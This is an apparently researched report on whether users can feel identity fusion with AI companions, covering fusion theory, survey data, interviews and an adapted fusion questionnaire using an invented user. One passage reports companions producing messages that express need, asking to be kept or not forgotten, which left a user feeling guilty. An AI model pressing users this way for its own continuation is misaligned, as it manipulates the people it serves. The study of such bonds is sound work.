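# Identity fusion with AI companions and what it predicts about user behavior

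## What is identity fusion?

Identity fusion is a feeling of being one with something outside oneself, such as a group, another person or a cause. Fused people keep an active sense of their personal self, and they believe that they and the target of the fusion make each other stronger. In surveys and experiments, people who score high on fusion with a country, a religion or a football club say they are more willing than others to fight or die for it.

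Psychologists developed the concept of identity fusion to explain terrorists, and later applied it to soldiers and sports fans. Many people now treat an AI system as a friend, partner or confidant, and some say the bond has strengthened their sense of who they are. If such a bond amounts to fusion, studies of fusion among people suggest that these users might defend the system, make sacrifices for it and perhaps do what it tells them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that gave AI users a full fusion questionnaire about their AI and then measured this kind of behaviour. Much of the case for these predictions therefore rests on analogy and related measures.

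### Why would anyone die for a group?

Identity fusion theory grew out of conversations that began in 2005 between William Swann of the University of Texas at Austin and Ángel Gómez of Spain's National Distance Education University. Terrorists had attacked both their countries, striking the Twin Towers in 2001 and commuter trains in Madrid in 2004. As Swann, Klein and Gómez recount in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)* (2024), the two men searched the research literature for an explanation of the attackers' motives. They found plenty on collective emotion, including Émile Durkheim's "collective effervescence" and the anthropologist Victor Turner's "communitas", an intense feeling of togetherness, but much less on how people who die for a group understand themselves.

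The leading account of how people relate to their groups was social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. It dealt mainly with prejudice and discrimination, and held that people align themselves with a group partly to think well of themselves. That seemed a weak motive for suicide. In the first paper on fusion, Swann, Gomez and colleagues (2009) argued that noticing how much one has in common with fellow members may not be enough to make anyone die for them, and that someone who does must be thinking about what he can do for the group rather than what it can do for him. Swann and Talaifar (2018) recall the original hunch that suicide bombers' personal selves had fused with the group, so that even if they died, they lived on in it.

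### Two selves, both switched on

Fusion theory borrows a distinction from social identity theory between the personal self and the social self. The personal self consists of individual traits, such as being assertive or careful, and the social self consists of group memberships, such as being a Spaniard or a Democrat. In the classic version of social identity theory, the two compete. When people focus on their group membership, the personal self fades, and they see themselves and other members as interchangeable. Swann and Gómez proposed that in strongly fused people both selves stay active and motivate the same behavior.

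If the personal and group selves compete, activating someone's personal self should weaken their devotion to the group, whereas in a fused person it should strengthen it. The 2009 experiments tested this by giving participants unexpectedly positive feedback about their personal qualities. Swann's earlier work on self-verification had found that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their self-view is negative, so praise that doesn't fit is disturbing. Criticism would have been harder to interpret, because a reaction to it might only be hurt pride. After the praise, strongly fused participants endorsed fighting and dying for the group more than before, but weakly fused participants did not. A third experiment asked people to imagine a physical attack on either themselves or their group, and both versions had the same effect on strongly fused participants. These are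 questionnaire answers rather than observed behavior, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the personal self is no longer active.

### Oneness and reciprocal strength

Two feelings define fusion. The first is oneness, a strong emotional closeness in which the border between self and target becomes porous. The 2009 paper described the border as "blurred", but Swann and other fusion researchers withdrew that word in 2012 because it implied that fused people lose sight of who they are.

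The other defining feeling is reciprocal strength, the sense that the target makes me strong and I make the target strong. In *On the Nature of Identity Fusion*, Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues (2011) included both directions in the verbal fusion scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "I am strong because of my group" and "I make my group strong". They also proposed that fusion leads to action because people who feel at one with a group, and trust that its members would do anything for them as they would for the members, come to feel both capable of acting for the group and safe in doing so. In their data, these feelings of agency and invulnerability statistically accounted for the link between fusion and the endorsement of extreme acts.

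Swann and colleagues say that asking why a strongly fused person defends the group makes about as much sense as asking why someone protects an arm or a leg. They also note a limit to the comparison. Fusion predicts willingness to fight for the group and to have the group fight for oneself. But while someone might give up a leg to stay alive, fusion does not predict willingness to sacrifice the group for oneself.

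Fusion is also specific to a particular person and target. How strongly people fused with their religion was nearly unrelated to how strongly they fused with their country, and fusion showed no relation to the Big Five personality traits. People therefore probably don't have a general tendency to fuse that would extend to any target, including an AI.

### One user, described four ways

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish fusion from several other bonds. Nora, an invented user, talks every evening on a companion app with a persona named Eli. A persona is the named character a user talks to, as distinct from the model that produces it and the company that runs it.

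Suppose Nora is close to Eli. She tells it things she tells few others, and she has begun to see her own day partly through its comments. Psychologists measure this closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, on which people pick a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they feel to someone. The first fusion scale adapted those circles. But Nora can be close to Eli without believing that she makes it stronger or being willing to make sacrifices for it.

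Or suppose Nora is attached to Eli. She wants security from Eli, so she opens the app to calm down when work goes badly, and an outage distresses her. Attachment can exist without fusion. Before about 18 months of age, infants bond with a caregiver but do not yet have an idea of themselves as distinct individuals, so they have no personal self to fuse. In older people, attachment and fusion are harder to tell apart. The psychologist Elaine Reese and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse treat them as distinct, with separate origins, whereas Swann and colleagues suspect a large overlap, since both involve an intense feeling of oneness. Nora's distress during an outage would therefore show attachment, but not whether she is also fused.

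Identification requires a group, so Nora could not identify with Eli, but she could identify with the app's users. She would think of herself as one of them, enjoy good press about the app and wince at mockery of it. In those moments her personal traits would not matter much, because she would be interchangeable with any other user. If the app became an embarrassment, she might quietly stop thinking of herself as one of its users. After the 2008 elections in Spain and the United States, supporters who identified with their political party behaved in roughly this way, revelling in victory and distancing themselves from defeat. Supporters who were fused with their party took both outcomes personally.

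If Nora is fused with Eli, she feels that Eli is part of who she is, but she remains herself, with her own temper and jokes. She believes that Eli makes her braver and that she has made Eli into something it would not be without her. She takes an insult to Eli as an insult to herself. If the company announced that it was retiring the persona, the theory suggests she would fight the decision as well as grieve. This is an inference that extends findings about countries and comrades to software.

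### Is it just very strong identification?

Measures of fusion have generally predicted extreme behaviour for a group better than measures of identification, which led some to call fusion "identification on steroids". Swann and colleagues reject the phrase because they think the two differ in kind, as a horse's gallop differs from a fast walk in its gait and the muscle fibres it uses. On their account, strongly identified people act from the social self alone and serve the group to enhance themselves, while strongly fused people act from both the personal and social selves and serve it for its own sake.

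Measurements partly support the claim that fusion is distinct from identification. In a sample of 1,000 people, items from the verbal fusion scale and an identification scale formed two separate clusters. Fusion correlated weakly with two well-known identification scales (.26 and .23) but more strongly with a third (.56), with which it shared nearly a third of its variance. How distinct fusion looks therefore depends a good deal on which identification scale researchers use. Two questionnaires can also differ statistically even if they reflect the same mechanism. The experiments with unexpected praise are better evidence for a separate mechanism, because the two theories predict effects in opposite directions. However, those experiments test fusion against the classic social identity theory of the 1970s and 1980s. Several researchers in that tradition had already criticized the claim that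 the personal self gives way to the group, and Swann and colleagues say they argue against the classic version because the later revisions contradict one another.

Siromahov and Hata (2023) make the most sustained criticism of the theory in *Rethinking Identity Fusion*. They find that it defines the same concept in several ways that do not overlap. For example, they quote a 2020 review that describes the boundary between personal and social identity as becoming "indistinguishable", an idea Swann had withdrawn eight years earlier. They also object to treating identities as mental representations that can merge, because any two representations might merge, which leaves no obvious limit on what a person could fuse with. Finally, they argue that newer research increasingly fails to distinguish fusion from identification, and that the term has become less specific.

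This criticism doesn't overturn the finding that high scorers report more willingness to sacrifice, since a scale can predict well even when the theory behind it is muddled. But it is a bigger problem for research on chatbots than on countries. A high fusion score for an AI might reflect little more than strong commitment. The concept was also useful because it differed from identification with a group, and that contrast is hard to draw when there is no group.

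### The 2024 revision

Gomez et al. (2020) summarise the four principles of the original 2012 theory. The personal self stays active and serves the group (the agentic personal self). Personal and social identity combine to drive behaviour (identity synergy). Fused people value fellow members as unique individuals (relational ties). Once fused, people tend to remain so (irrevocability). Comprehensive Identity Fusion Theory, the 2024 revision, relies entirely on identity synergy.

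| | Original theory (2012) | Revised theory (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Agentic personal self, identity synergy, relational ties, irrevocability | Identity synergy |
| Targets | Groups | Groups, individuals, values, ideologies, brands, creatures |
| What makes a target attractive | Unspecified | Clarity, consistency, congruence |
| Immediate causes | Painful experiences | Self-verification, shared essence, emotionally compelling experiences |
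| Causes of defusion (the reversal of fusion) | Removal of the group | Reduction, removal or replacement of the target |

The change in what people can fuse with required some of the other changes. A person can be fused with liberty, but liberty has no members who could feel like family, so family feeling could no longer be essential to fusion. It becomes one of several contributors, and the mutual strengthening of self and target remains at the core. The change was more gradual than it looks in the table, because the 2012 paper had already allowed for fusion with God, a calling and brands.

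Swann and colleagues describe three properties that make a target of fusion attractive. A clear target has well-defined features; patriotism is clearer than happiness. A consistent target keeps supplying whatever drew the person to it. A congruent target fits the person's other values and identities. They offer these mainly as proposals and call the topic "ripe for investigation". Their list of targets contains no AI systems, but they would include any entity with "distinctive and readily identifiable qualities", and an AI persona with a name and a stable manner seems to qualify. Siromahov and Hata complain that such criteria are too easy to meet.

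### AI companions and how common they are

In this report, an AI companion is any AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it for that purpose. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI, where people talk with customisable characters, as a platform whose primary purpose is to meet social needs, unlike a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. However, *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of the companion app Replika and found that companion and assistant uses overlap.

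The best British figures come from a survey that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran before a trial of AI language, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They questioned 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants (68%), and only 5% used AI designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have turned to AI for these reasons.

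A newer American figure is similar. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the share of US adult internet users who have significant emotional or social interactions with AI at 27%. According to Kim (2026), in the Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults in May 2026 and drew from them a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users. Half of those who used chatbots for emotional or social interaction said that the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, and some called the AI a friend or companion. However, Kim describes the 27% as people who bring personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot, which is much looser than "significant" interaction. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology might fit Kim's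 description but not Elon's.

The British and American figures differ in question, country and population, so comparing them can't show a trend. General use is rising. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The people who might be fused with an AI must be a small share of users. The 4% of British adults who seek companionship or support from AI every day are a better group in which to look for them than the 33%, though even daily use measures habit rather than fusion.

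The way some users talk about AI companions makes fusion worth asking about. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users said their AI companions affirmed or strengthened their sense of self. One said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words for the AI "has this effect of sharpening my world views". Another felt more confident, but could not tell whether that came from the AI's ready affirmation or from working through psychological difficulties. Being understood and becoming surer of oneself are close to what fusion researchers mean by self-verification and drawing strength from a target. But fusion would also require users to believe that they make the AI strong, which these accounts don't describe.

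## Can a person fuse with an AI companion?

The nearest precedents for fusion with an AI companion, which is neither a group nor a human being, are studies of people who fused with romantic partners or brands. Swann and colleagues cite Joo and Park (2017) and Walsh and Neff (2018) as evidence that people fuse with romantic partners, which is the closest parallel for users who call their AI a boyfriend or a wife. They also cite Lin and Sung (2014), among others, on fusion with brands, and suggest that people who fuse with a brand stay loyal to it. Neither parallel is complete, because a human partner actually benefits from support and a brand doesn't have personal conversations with its customers.

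Studies of twins show that a person can fuse with one particular individual. Vázquez and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in three studies, published in 2017 and summarised by Swann's group. Identical twins were more strongly fused with their twin than fraternal twins were. They also wanted more contact with their twin, forgave more readily after a disappointment, and were more willing to make sacrifices. In each study, fusion statistically accounted for the difference between the two kinds of twins.

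The target least like a group is Cecil, a lion killed by an American trophy hunter. After the story went viral, thousands of people gave money to WildCRU, a conservation organisation. Buhrmester, Burnham and colleagues (2018) found that strong fusion with Cecil predicted whether people donated nine months later. The outcome was a donation, whereas most fusion studies ask people what they would be willing to do. Few donors can have met Cecil, and their money could not help him because he was dead. Swann and colleagues think he had come to stand for a value, and they suggest treating fusion with animals and brands as a form of fusion with values.

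A user might therefore fuse with a companion as a particular individual, as with a twin, or as a symbol, as with Cecil. The two kinds of fusion would lead to different behaviour. Whether either is likely depends on what causes fusion and whether a companion can provide that cause.

### Being known

Of the proposed causes of fusion, companions seem best able to provide self-verification, which means being seen by others as one sees oneself. *Feeling Understood Fosters Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Vázquez and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies that tested this cause. Three were surveys of Spaniards. In one, 283 people answered questions about their country; in another, 644 answered about freedom; in the third, 145 answered about a leader they chose, often the prime minister or their boss. Participants rated how much their country, freedom or the leader made them feel understood and able to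 be themselves, then completed the verbal fusion scale and the fight-and-die scale.

The more understood people felt, the more fused they were, with correlations of .39 for the country, .54 for freedom and .51 for the leader. Once the researchers took fusion into account, feeling understood no longer predicted willingness to fight and die.

Average fusion with freedom, an abstract idea that can't understand anyone, was 3.18 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.17 for the country and 1.24 for the leader. The three samples were different people, and the freedom survey took place soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may have raised its scores. Still, a target without a mind can score relatively high on this questionnaire. However, the leader's low score suggests that fusion with a single individual outside one's close circle is uncommon, which is a reason for caution about AI companions.

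Surveys can't show which feeling came first, so the team also ran two experiments. In the first, 109 people who had taken part in a related study ten to twelve months earlier accepted an offer to learn more about themselves. Some read that psychology professors from several Spanish universities had examined their answers and come to see them much as they saw themselves. The others read that the system was taking longer than expected. Those who read about the professors then scored higher on fusion with Spain (2.65 against 2.06) and on willingness to fight and die for it (1.15 against 0.60).

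The second experiment measured the same 209 people twice, four months apart. Fusion with Spain rose from 2.29 to 2.84 among those who received the matching evaluation, and fell from 2.20 to 1.92 among those who learned that their evaluation wasn't ready.

This is the best causal evidence on how fusion starts, but the shifts were modest and the researchers measured them immediately after the message. About a third of the difference in the second experiment came from the decline in the comparison group. That group received no evaluation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being understood from the effect of getting any reply or enjoying professors' interest.

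A further complication in applying this to AI companions is that participants were understood by psychologists but became more fused with Spain. Gómez and colleagues explain this through ties to fellow members. They propose that being understood by some Spaniards makes a person feel closer to Spaniards in general, which increases fusion with the country. A survey of 482 people was consistent with this explanation, though it measured everything at one time. Interviews with 148 imprisoned gang members were consistent with the broader pattern. Those who said that feeling understood was a reason for their bond with the gang were more fused with it, and more willing to give up prison income or contact with their families for its sake.

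Unlike a fellow Spaniard or gang member, an AI companion doesn't belong to a group the user is in. A user who feels understood by a companion might fuse with the companion itself, as the leader survey suggests, or with whatever it seems to represent.

Some users of AI companions describe feeling known by them. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users recruited from Reddit forums, and participants spoke of a firmer sense of self. One, whose late father was the only person who had really understood them, said of the AI that "it just gets me". Another said that their companion could sometimes predict why they were anxious, because it remembered what they had taught it. A third spoke to more than a hundred people a day at work and still missed what they called an "'I know you' kind of conversation". Eom and Renner argue that memory makes this possible by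 turning separate chats into a history. Because the participants belonged to forums about AI companions, they probably value the bond more than most users do.

Being known is different from being praised, though. Married people who think badly of themselves tend to withdraw from a spouse who thinks better of them. Rousis and colleagues found in 2023 that incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, were more fused with other incels when they felt those men saw them accurately, whether their self-view was flattering or not. If that holds for AI, a companion that affirms everything would match how confident users see themselves, but not how users with a low opinion of themselves do. Constant warmth might comfort those users without making them more fused with the companion.

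Users can also build a companion that isn't warm. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with AI, most of them young women on the Chinese platform rednote. One had modelled her companion on a man who had rejected her, and had written into its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend and the companion refused, she felt that a real person had turned her down again. The refusal may have confirmed how she saw herself or may only have hurt her.

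### Shared blood, shared values

If fusion required shared biology, no one could fuse with an AI. Elaine Reese and Harvey Whitehouse come close to saying it does in early childhood, though Swann and colleagues doubt this. By Swann and colleagues' account, Reese and Whitehouse's 2021 paper holds that small children fuse with relatives by recognising a physical resemblance, while attachment grows out of interaction. Reese and Whitehouse speculate that an adopted child who rarely saw its biological mother would become attached to the adoptive mother but fused with the biological one. On that view, Nora, the invented user, could grow ever more attached to Eli without fusing. Swann's group thinks the quality of care contributes far more than recognising kinship.

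In the twin studies, identical twins reported more fusion than fraternal twins. This could be because they share more genes, but it could also be because they look more alike and other people often treat them alike. In a 2014 experiment, Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues prompted people to think about either the biological traits or the values they shared with their group. Among strongly fused participants, both prompts strengthened the feeling that other members were family, and that feeling went with greater support for extreme sacrifice. Because these participants were already fused, the experiment shows that shared values can intensify a bond, but not that they can start one.

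A chatbot can easily appear to share someone's values. One Replika user interviewed for *Digital Companionship* suspected he was mildly autistic and felt that his way of thinking matched the AI's. A participant in Pang and colleagues' study asked her companion a question she had once asked someone she loved, received the same answer, and felt she had found a soulmate.

People are impressed to find that others in a group share their values partly because the others came to those values independently. An AI companion's agreement may only repeat what the user has typed. A 71-year-old Replika user saw this as a danger, saying, "Everything about her echoes everything from you." He thought it removed the negotiation through which people in a relationship grow. However, fusion questionnaires don't cover where a resemblance came from, and a user who hasn't noticed the repetition may be as moved by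 it as by agreement that someone reached independently.

Users can also create family ties through fiction. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* quotes a Character.AI user who had made the members of the rock band Blink-182 into an adoptive family. The woman who had cloned the man who rejected her also built a persona of her dead grandmother. At first it seemed to her like a stereotype of an old person, insisting on early bedtimes. Then, while she was crossing a street, one reply felt so much like her grandmother speaking that she burst into tears. If she was fused with anyone in that moment, it may have been her grandmother rather than the AI.

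### Shared ordeals and shared routines

Whitehouse's best-known proposal is that people fuse by suffering together, in painful rituals or in frontline combat. He and his colleagues have linked shared experience to fusion among Libyan insurgents, Indonesian Muslim fundamentalists and Brazilian football hooligans. Swann and colleagues accept that ordeals can bond people but object to treating them as the main cause of fusion. Combat also isolates people and leaves some with post-traumatic stress. In a study that followed university students through hazing, good experiences rather than bad ones predicted bonding. People who made simple rhythmic movements in time with others reported more fusion than people who moved out of time. Swann's group also suspects that ordeals work partly through self-verification, because comrades under pressure come to know one another well.

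A companion doesn't go through a user's ordeals, though it is available during them and the user may be deeply grateful for its help. One of Eom and Renner's participants turned to AI after waking at night unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was beginning. Another said that it had pulled them out of "dark spaces that nothing else could".

The closest thing to a shared loss in these interviews comes from a user whose chatbot had stored a memory of talking with someone who later died. The user took comfort in not being the only one who had that memory.

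Users and companions also share events they invent. A man who described himself as married to his Replika was expecting a virtual child with it. Through text and voice, another user's companion took her to an amusement park, set off fireworks and proposed with a ring. It is an open question whether invented events can fuse people as real ones seem to.

Routine may matter more than any of this. Swann and colleagues believe that many of the strongest bonds form gradually, as people live alongside each other for months or years. Companion users often describe similar daily contact. One has coffee with the companion in the morning, checks in around lunch and again later in the day, and spends the evening with it. In the study by Pang and colleagues, people who had been involved for more than ten months tended to say that the boundary between a virtual and a real relationship had moved or blurred.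 This is consistent with bonds forming gradually, but people who never came to see the relationship as real may have left before ten months.

### Clarity, consistency and congruence

Companions fit unevenly with the three properties that Swann and colleagues think make a target attractive.

AI companions are clear targets for fusion, since a persona has a name, a manner and often a voice and a face. Swann and colleagues expect direct contact to make a target clearer than second-hand knowledge does, and companion users have plenty of direct contact. But a persona lacks a firm boundary. One Character.AI user complained about the many versions of the god Poseidon on the platform because they wanted only the one from a particular video game. Five of the 30 people interviewed by Pang and colleagues had several AI companions and no single favourite.

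In one sense, a companion is more consistent than any friend. A disabled woman who rarely left her home valued her Replika because it was "not going to walk away". But companions forget things, and updates can change how they talk. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* analysed 22,374 posts by Character.AI users, most of them labelled by a language model. In about 23% of the posts, users said they expected the character to keep track of the conversation and its own identity, often because it had just failed to. One user wrote a summary every four messages so the character wouldn't forget the plot. Another had specified that a character was short, but in its replies it still "towers over" the user.

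According to identity fusion theory, such failures should limit fusion. Swann and his colleagues give the example of imprisoned jihadists who had joined the movement for its professed values and left when they saw how its members behaved. But two habits of companion users may weaken this effect.

One habit is to blame something other than the persona. The woman who trusted her Replika not to walk away once had nightmares after it produced a scene of sexualised violence. She said "this is not them" but programming that they don't control, and in her eyes the persona had not changed. The other habit is repair. Users edit replies, rewrite character descriptions and correct mistakes. The same woman backed up her companion's chats at least once a month because she felt she owed it that as a partner. This work could persuade a user that the companion depends on her, which is half of what reciprocal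 strength requires. If so, an unreliable companion might lose some users and bind others more closely, though no fusion study has tested this.

Users can easily make a companion congruent with their wishes. Nineteen of the 30 people in the rednote study designed theirs with their own emotional needs in mind, and a divorced Replika user liked that his was a "blank slate" without the baggage that people bring. But in the theory, congruence also includes fit with the person's other identities and values, and many companions do worse on that. About a third of those interviewed for *Digital Companionship* reported negative consequences, including shame. One man kept his relationship from family and friends because they "would think I am crazy". Hiding a companion from everyone one knows must make it harder to treat it as part of oneself.

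### Which part of the AI?

Someone described as fused with an AI could be fused with the persona, the model that produces it, the company, the other users or the cause of AI rights. People can separate targets that outsiders group together. In one study, most Trump supporters were more loyal to Trump than to the Republican Party, while Clinton supporters were more fused with their party than with Clinton.

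Suppose the company behind Nora's app announces that Eli will run on a new model starting next month and sound different, and that a rival company offers to import her chat history. Fusion theory's prediction depends on what Nora is fused with.

| If Nora is fused with | She would probably | She would care less about |
|---|---|---|
| Eli, the persona | Save the chats and rebuild Eli with the rival | Which company or model runs Eli |
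| The old model | Demand that it stay available, even under another name | Eli's name and backstory |
| The company | Defend the change and argue with its critics | Losing Eli's old manner |
| The app's other users | Stay or leave with them, and help those who take it badly | Which app they end up using |
| The cause of AI rights | Campaign against shutting down any model, including the rival's | Eli in particular |

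Nobody has tested these inferences, but if they are right, a user fused with the persona could come to oppose the company rather than serve its interests. One woman in the rednote study described trembling for fear of losing her companion to "the edicts of the platform", and several participants had already moved between platforms.

A person may also fuse with several related targets. Swann and colleagues describe "fusion clusters", in which fusion with one target strengthens fusion with another. Spaniards who were more fused with President Zelensky, for instance, also tended to be more fused with freedom. *Digital Companionship* reports a possible parallel in its survey of 202 heavy users. Support for the rights of one's own chatbot correlated strongly with support for AI rights in general (.78 for ChatGPT users and .72 for Replika users), even after the researchers controlled for general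 attitudes to AI. Part of this correlation must come from wording, since one questionnaire asked whether anyone should be able to turn off or kill the user's chatbot and the other asked the same about AIs. The survey also measured opinions about rights, which a person can hold without being fused with anything. Still, caring about one persona may lead a user to care about AI rights in general, or the reverse.

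### Can you strengthen something that has no stake?

Reciprocal strength, the sense that each side makes the other stronger, is the hardest part of fusion to find in a relationship with a chatbot. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whose view Pang and colleagues report, argues that real reciprocity is impossible with a language model because it has no consciousness. Applied to fusion, the objection is that a soldier can help a comrade who might die, and a citizen can help a country that might lose a war. If nothing can go well or badly for a chatbot, its user can't make it stronger and has at most a one-sided bond that feels like fusion.

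Pang and colleagues answer Turkle that users and the AI influence each other, citing research that suggests users' messages shape the AI's later replies. This answer is weak because a user can influence an AI without benefiting it.

A better reply is that fusion is a state of the user. The verbal fusion scale measures whether people believe that they make the target strong, and that belief can motivate them even if it is false. The theory allows fusion with freedom, which has no stake in anything, and with Cecil the lion, who was already dead. A critic could say that the theory is too broad in including them, which is close to what Siromahov and Hata think. But anyone who accepts those cases can't exclude chatbots for lacking a stake.

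The answer then depends on what users believe, and they are divided. Eight of the 15 Replika users and four of the 15 ChatGPT users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* thought their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop. This belief is the closest these interviews come to the statement "I make it strong". Some companions also produce messages that express need. One asked its user whether she would keep it for a year or two, or only until she found a more advanced AI. Another told a man that it hoped he wouldn't forget it while he was out with friends, and he felt guilty.

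Many users hold such beliefs only while they are talking to their companion. One woman told Pang and colleagues that she knew her companion was "just a server sitting somewhere", but that the butterflies in her stomach were real. Pang and colleagues compare this to the way players voluntarily suspend disbelief in a game. The man who called himself married to his Replika was "not ready" to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions, and he wouldn't fully commit to caring about its well-being as much as a human's. Users who hold these beliefs only during a conversation may not act on them when doing so would require a real sacrifice.

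Some users also treat the companion in ways that fit poorly with fusion. Among people, fusion is not associated with sacrificing the group for oneself. Yet one Replika user wanted to keep the right to turn their Replika off. Another was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a week's holiday from her. She begged it for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. She may have seen this as mending a quarrel, but she also altered her companion to spare herself pain.

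## Do fusion scales work when the target is an AI?

Psychologists measure fusion with either pictures of overlapping circles or statements that people agree or disagree with. They developed both to measure fusion with groups, and tested them mainly on how people feel about their country. A researcher could easily replace "Spain" with the name of an AI companion, such as "Eli", but it's much harder to establish that the answers would still measure fusion.

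### Circles and sentences

The pictorial scale, which dates from 2009, is a single question. Respondents choose one of five pictures, each with a small circle for the self and a larger circle for the group. The overlap grows from picture to picture, until the small circle is entirely inside the large one in the fifth. Researchers traditionally count only people who choose the fifth picture as fused, so they put someone who chooses the fourth in the same category as someone who chooses the first.

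They adopted this cut-off because Spaniards' answers about Spain formed two clusters instead of spreading evenly, but Gómez and colleagues warned in 2011 that the clusters might come from how people read the pictures' layout. The cut-off also leaves few fused people to study. In their samples, between 19% and 38% chose the fifth picture.

The larger circle suits a country, which contains its citizens, better than it suits a companion. If Nora feels that Eli has become part of her, she might want the small circle to represent Eli, but the scale has no picture for that.

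The verbal scale has seven statements, which respondents rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the score is the average rating. Gómez and colleagues describe these scores as following a bell curve, so there is no obvious point at which a person counts as fused.

A later tool, the Dynamic Identity Fusion Index, lets respondents drag the circles together on a screen, and the computer records how much they overlap. *Fusing concept to theory* (Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse, 2025), an overview of the three scales, recommends the pictures for people who read little and for surveys about several groups, where seven statements per group would tire respondents. It adds that researchers now commonly treat fusion as a matter of degree if the data allow it. The theory, though, often describes fused people as a distinct kind of person.

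### How well did the verbal scale do with countries?

The verbal scale is based on ten studies that Gómez and colleagues reported in 2011. They began with 13 statements, dropped one that confused Spaniards and one that confused Americans, and gave the statements to 1,981 Spanish students. They then removed four more using factor analysis, a method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together.

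The researchers wrote some of the remaining seven statements to capture oneness and others to capture reciprocal strength, but a single factor explained the answers better than two. Spaniards who felt at one with Spain also tended to feel that they and the country made each other strong. Users of AI companions may have one feeling without the other, and averaging the seven answers would then hide the difference.

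The scores were fairly stable. When 620 students answered again after six months, their two scores correlated at .71, compared with .56 for the pictorial scale and .44 for a measure of identification. Fusion was almost unrelated to empathy, aggressiveness and having a clear idea of oneself, so the scale probably does not measure one of those traits instead.

The team found a split between fusion and identification among 1,000 students, and found it again in a further sample of 889. The correlations between fusion and various identification scales are weaker evidence for the verbal scale, because they come from the 2009 work, which used the pictorial scale.

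The verbal scale also predicted how strongly students would endorse fighting and dying for Spain when asked six months later. One of its statements, about how much a person would do for the country, sounds similar to this outcome, but the researchers found that the fusion statements and the statements about fighting and dying formed separate factors.

This was a strong start for a new questionnaire, but most respondents were students at a Spanish distance-learning university, about 70% of them women, and the target of fusion was always a country.

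### Seven statements about Eli

The table rewrites the scale for Nora's companion. Her answers are invented.

| Statement about a country | Version for Eli | Nora's answer (0–6) | What else the answer might reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am one with my country | I am one with Eli | 4 | A line from a story they tell together |
| I feel immersed in my country | I feel immersed in Eli | 5 | Absorption in the chat |
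| I have a deep emotional bond with my country | I have a deep emotional bond with Eli | 6 | Closeness or attachment |
| My country is me | Eli is me | 2 | Having written Eli's character |
| I would do more for my country than other members would | I would do more for Eli than anyone else would | 6 | Nobody else knows Eli |
| I am strong because of my country | I am strong because of Eli | 4 | Gratitude for good advice |
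| I make my country strong | I make Eli strong | 1 | Doubt that software can be strong |

The statement about an emotional bond still makes the most sense when the target is an AI, but it is also the one that a user who was close or attached to Eli without being fused would most readily agree with.

"Immersed" means something different when the target is an AI, because people also use the word for films and games. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) tested 26 statements about dependence on large language models with 526 British users. On a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5, agreement averaged 3.36 for a statement about being immersed but only 2.37 for one about feeling less alone. People can apparently feel immersed in a chatbot without feeling much less alone.

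People who agree with "My country is me" don't mean it literally, but "Eli is me" could be close to literal if Nora wrote Eli's backstory and gave it her own sense of humour. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* describes Character.AI users as both "performers and directors", and a user who directs may agree with the statement in the way a novelist might say it of a character.

The statement comparing the respondent with other group members has no clear counterpart, because Nora and Eli are not a group. A researcher could ask whether Nora would do more for Eli than other users of the app would, but those users have their own companions and have never met hers. If the comparison is with anyone else at all, the statement is true almost by default. The researcher could also drop the statement, but in the American sample of 2011 it had the strongest link of all seven to the underlying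 factor (.85).

The item "I am strong because of Eli" makes sense for an AI companion, and some users say similar things. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* said that using an AI companion for a creative hobby "helps build a sense of self-sufficient confidence". But someone who feels self-sufficient might hesitate over "because of", which credits the AI.

The statement "I make my country strong" changes most when the target is an AI. Citizens can strengthen a country by working, voting, paying taxes or enlisting. A user might take "I make Eli strong" to mean that her corrections improve its replies, that her subscription pays for it, or that she comforts it when it sounds sad. Someone who regards ChatGPT purely as a tool could agree strongly because she thinks she improves its replies, while a devoted user could disagree because "strong" seems the wrong word for a character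 in an app. A researcher would have to ask people what they had in mind, and probably write several more specific statements.

Nora's answers add up to 28, an average of 4.0. The Spanish students averaged about 2.0 for Spain, so she looks much more fused with Eli than they were with their country. If the researcher drops the statement that makes a comparison with other people, her score falls to 3.67. If the researcher also drops the statements about immersion and emotional bonds, because they may measure absorption and closeness rather than fusion, it falls to 2.75.

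Nora also scores 4.25 on the four statements about oneness but only 2.5 on the two about strength, a gap that her average doesn't show. Another user who answered 4 to everything would average 4.0 and fit the definition of fusion better. If Nora chose the fourth picture on the pictorial scale, the traditional scoring would class her as not fused.

### Answering in character

Someone who role-plays every evening with an AI companion named Eli may answer a fusion questionnaire in character. She might agree with "I am one with Eli" because the character she plays feels that way, even if she doesn't.

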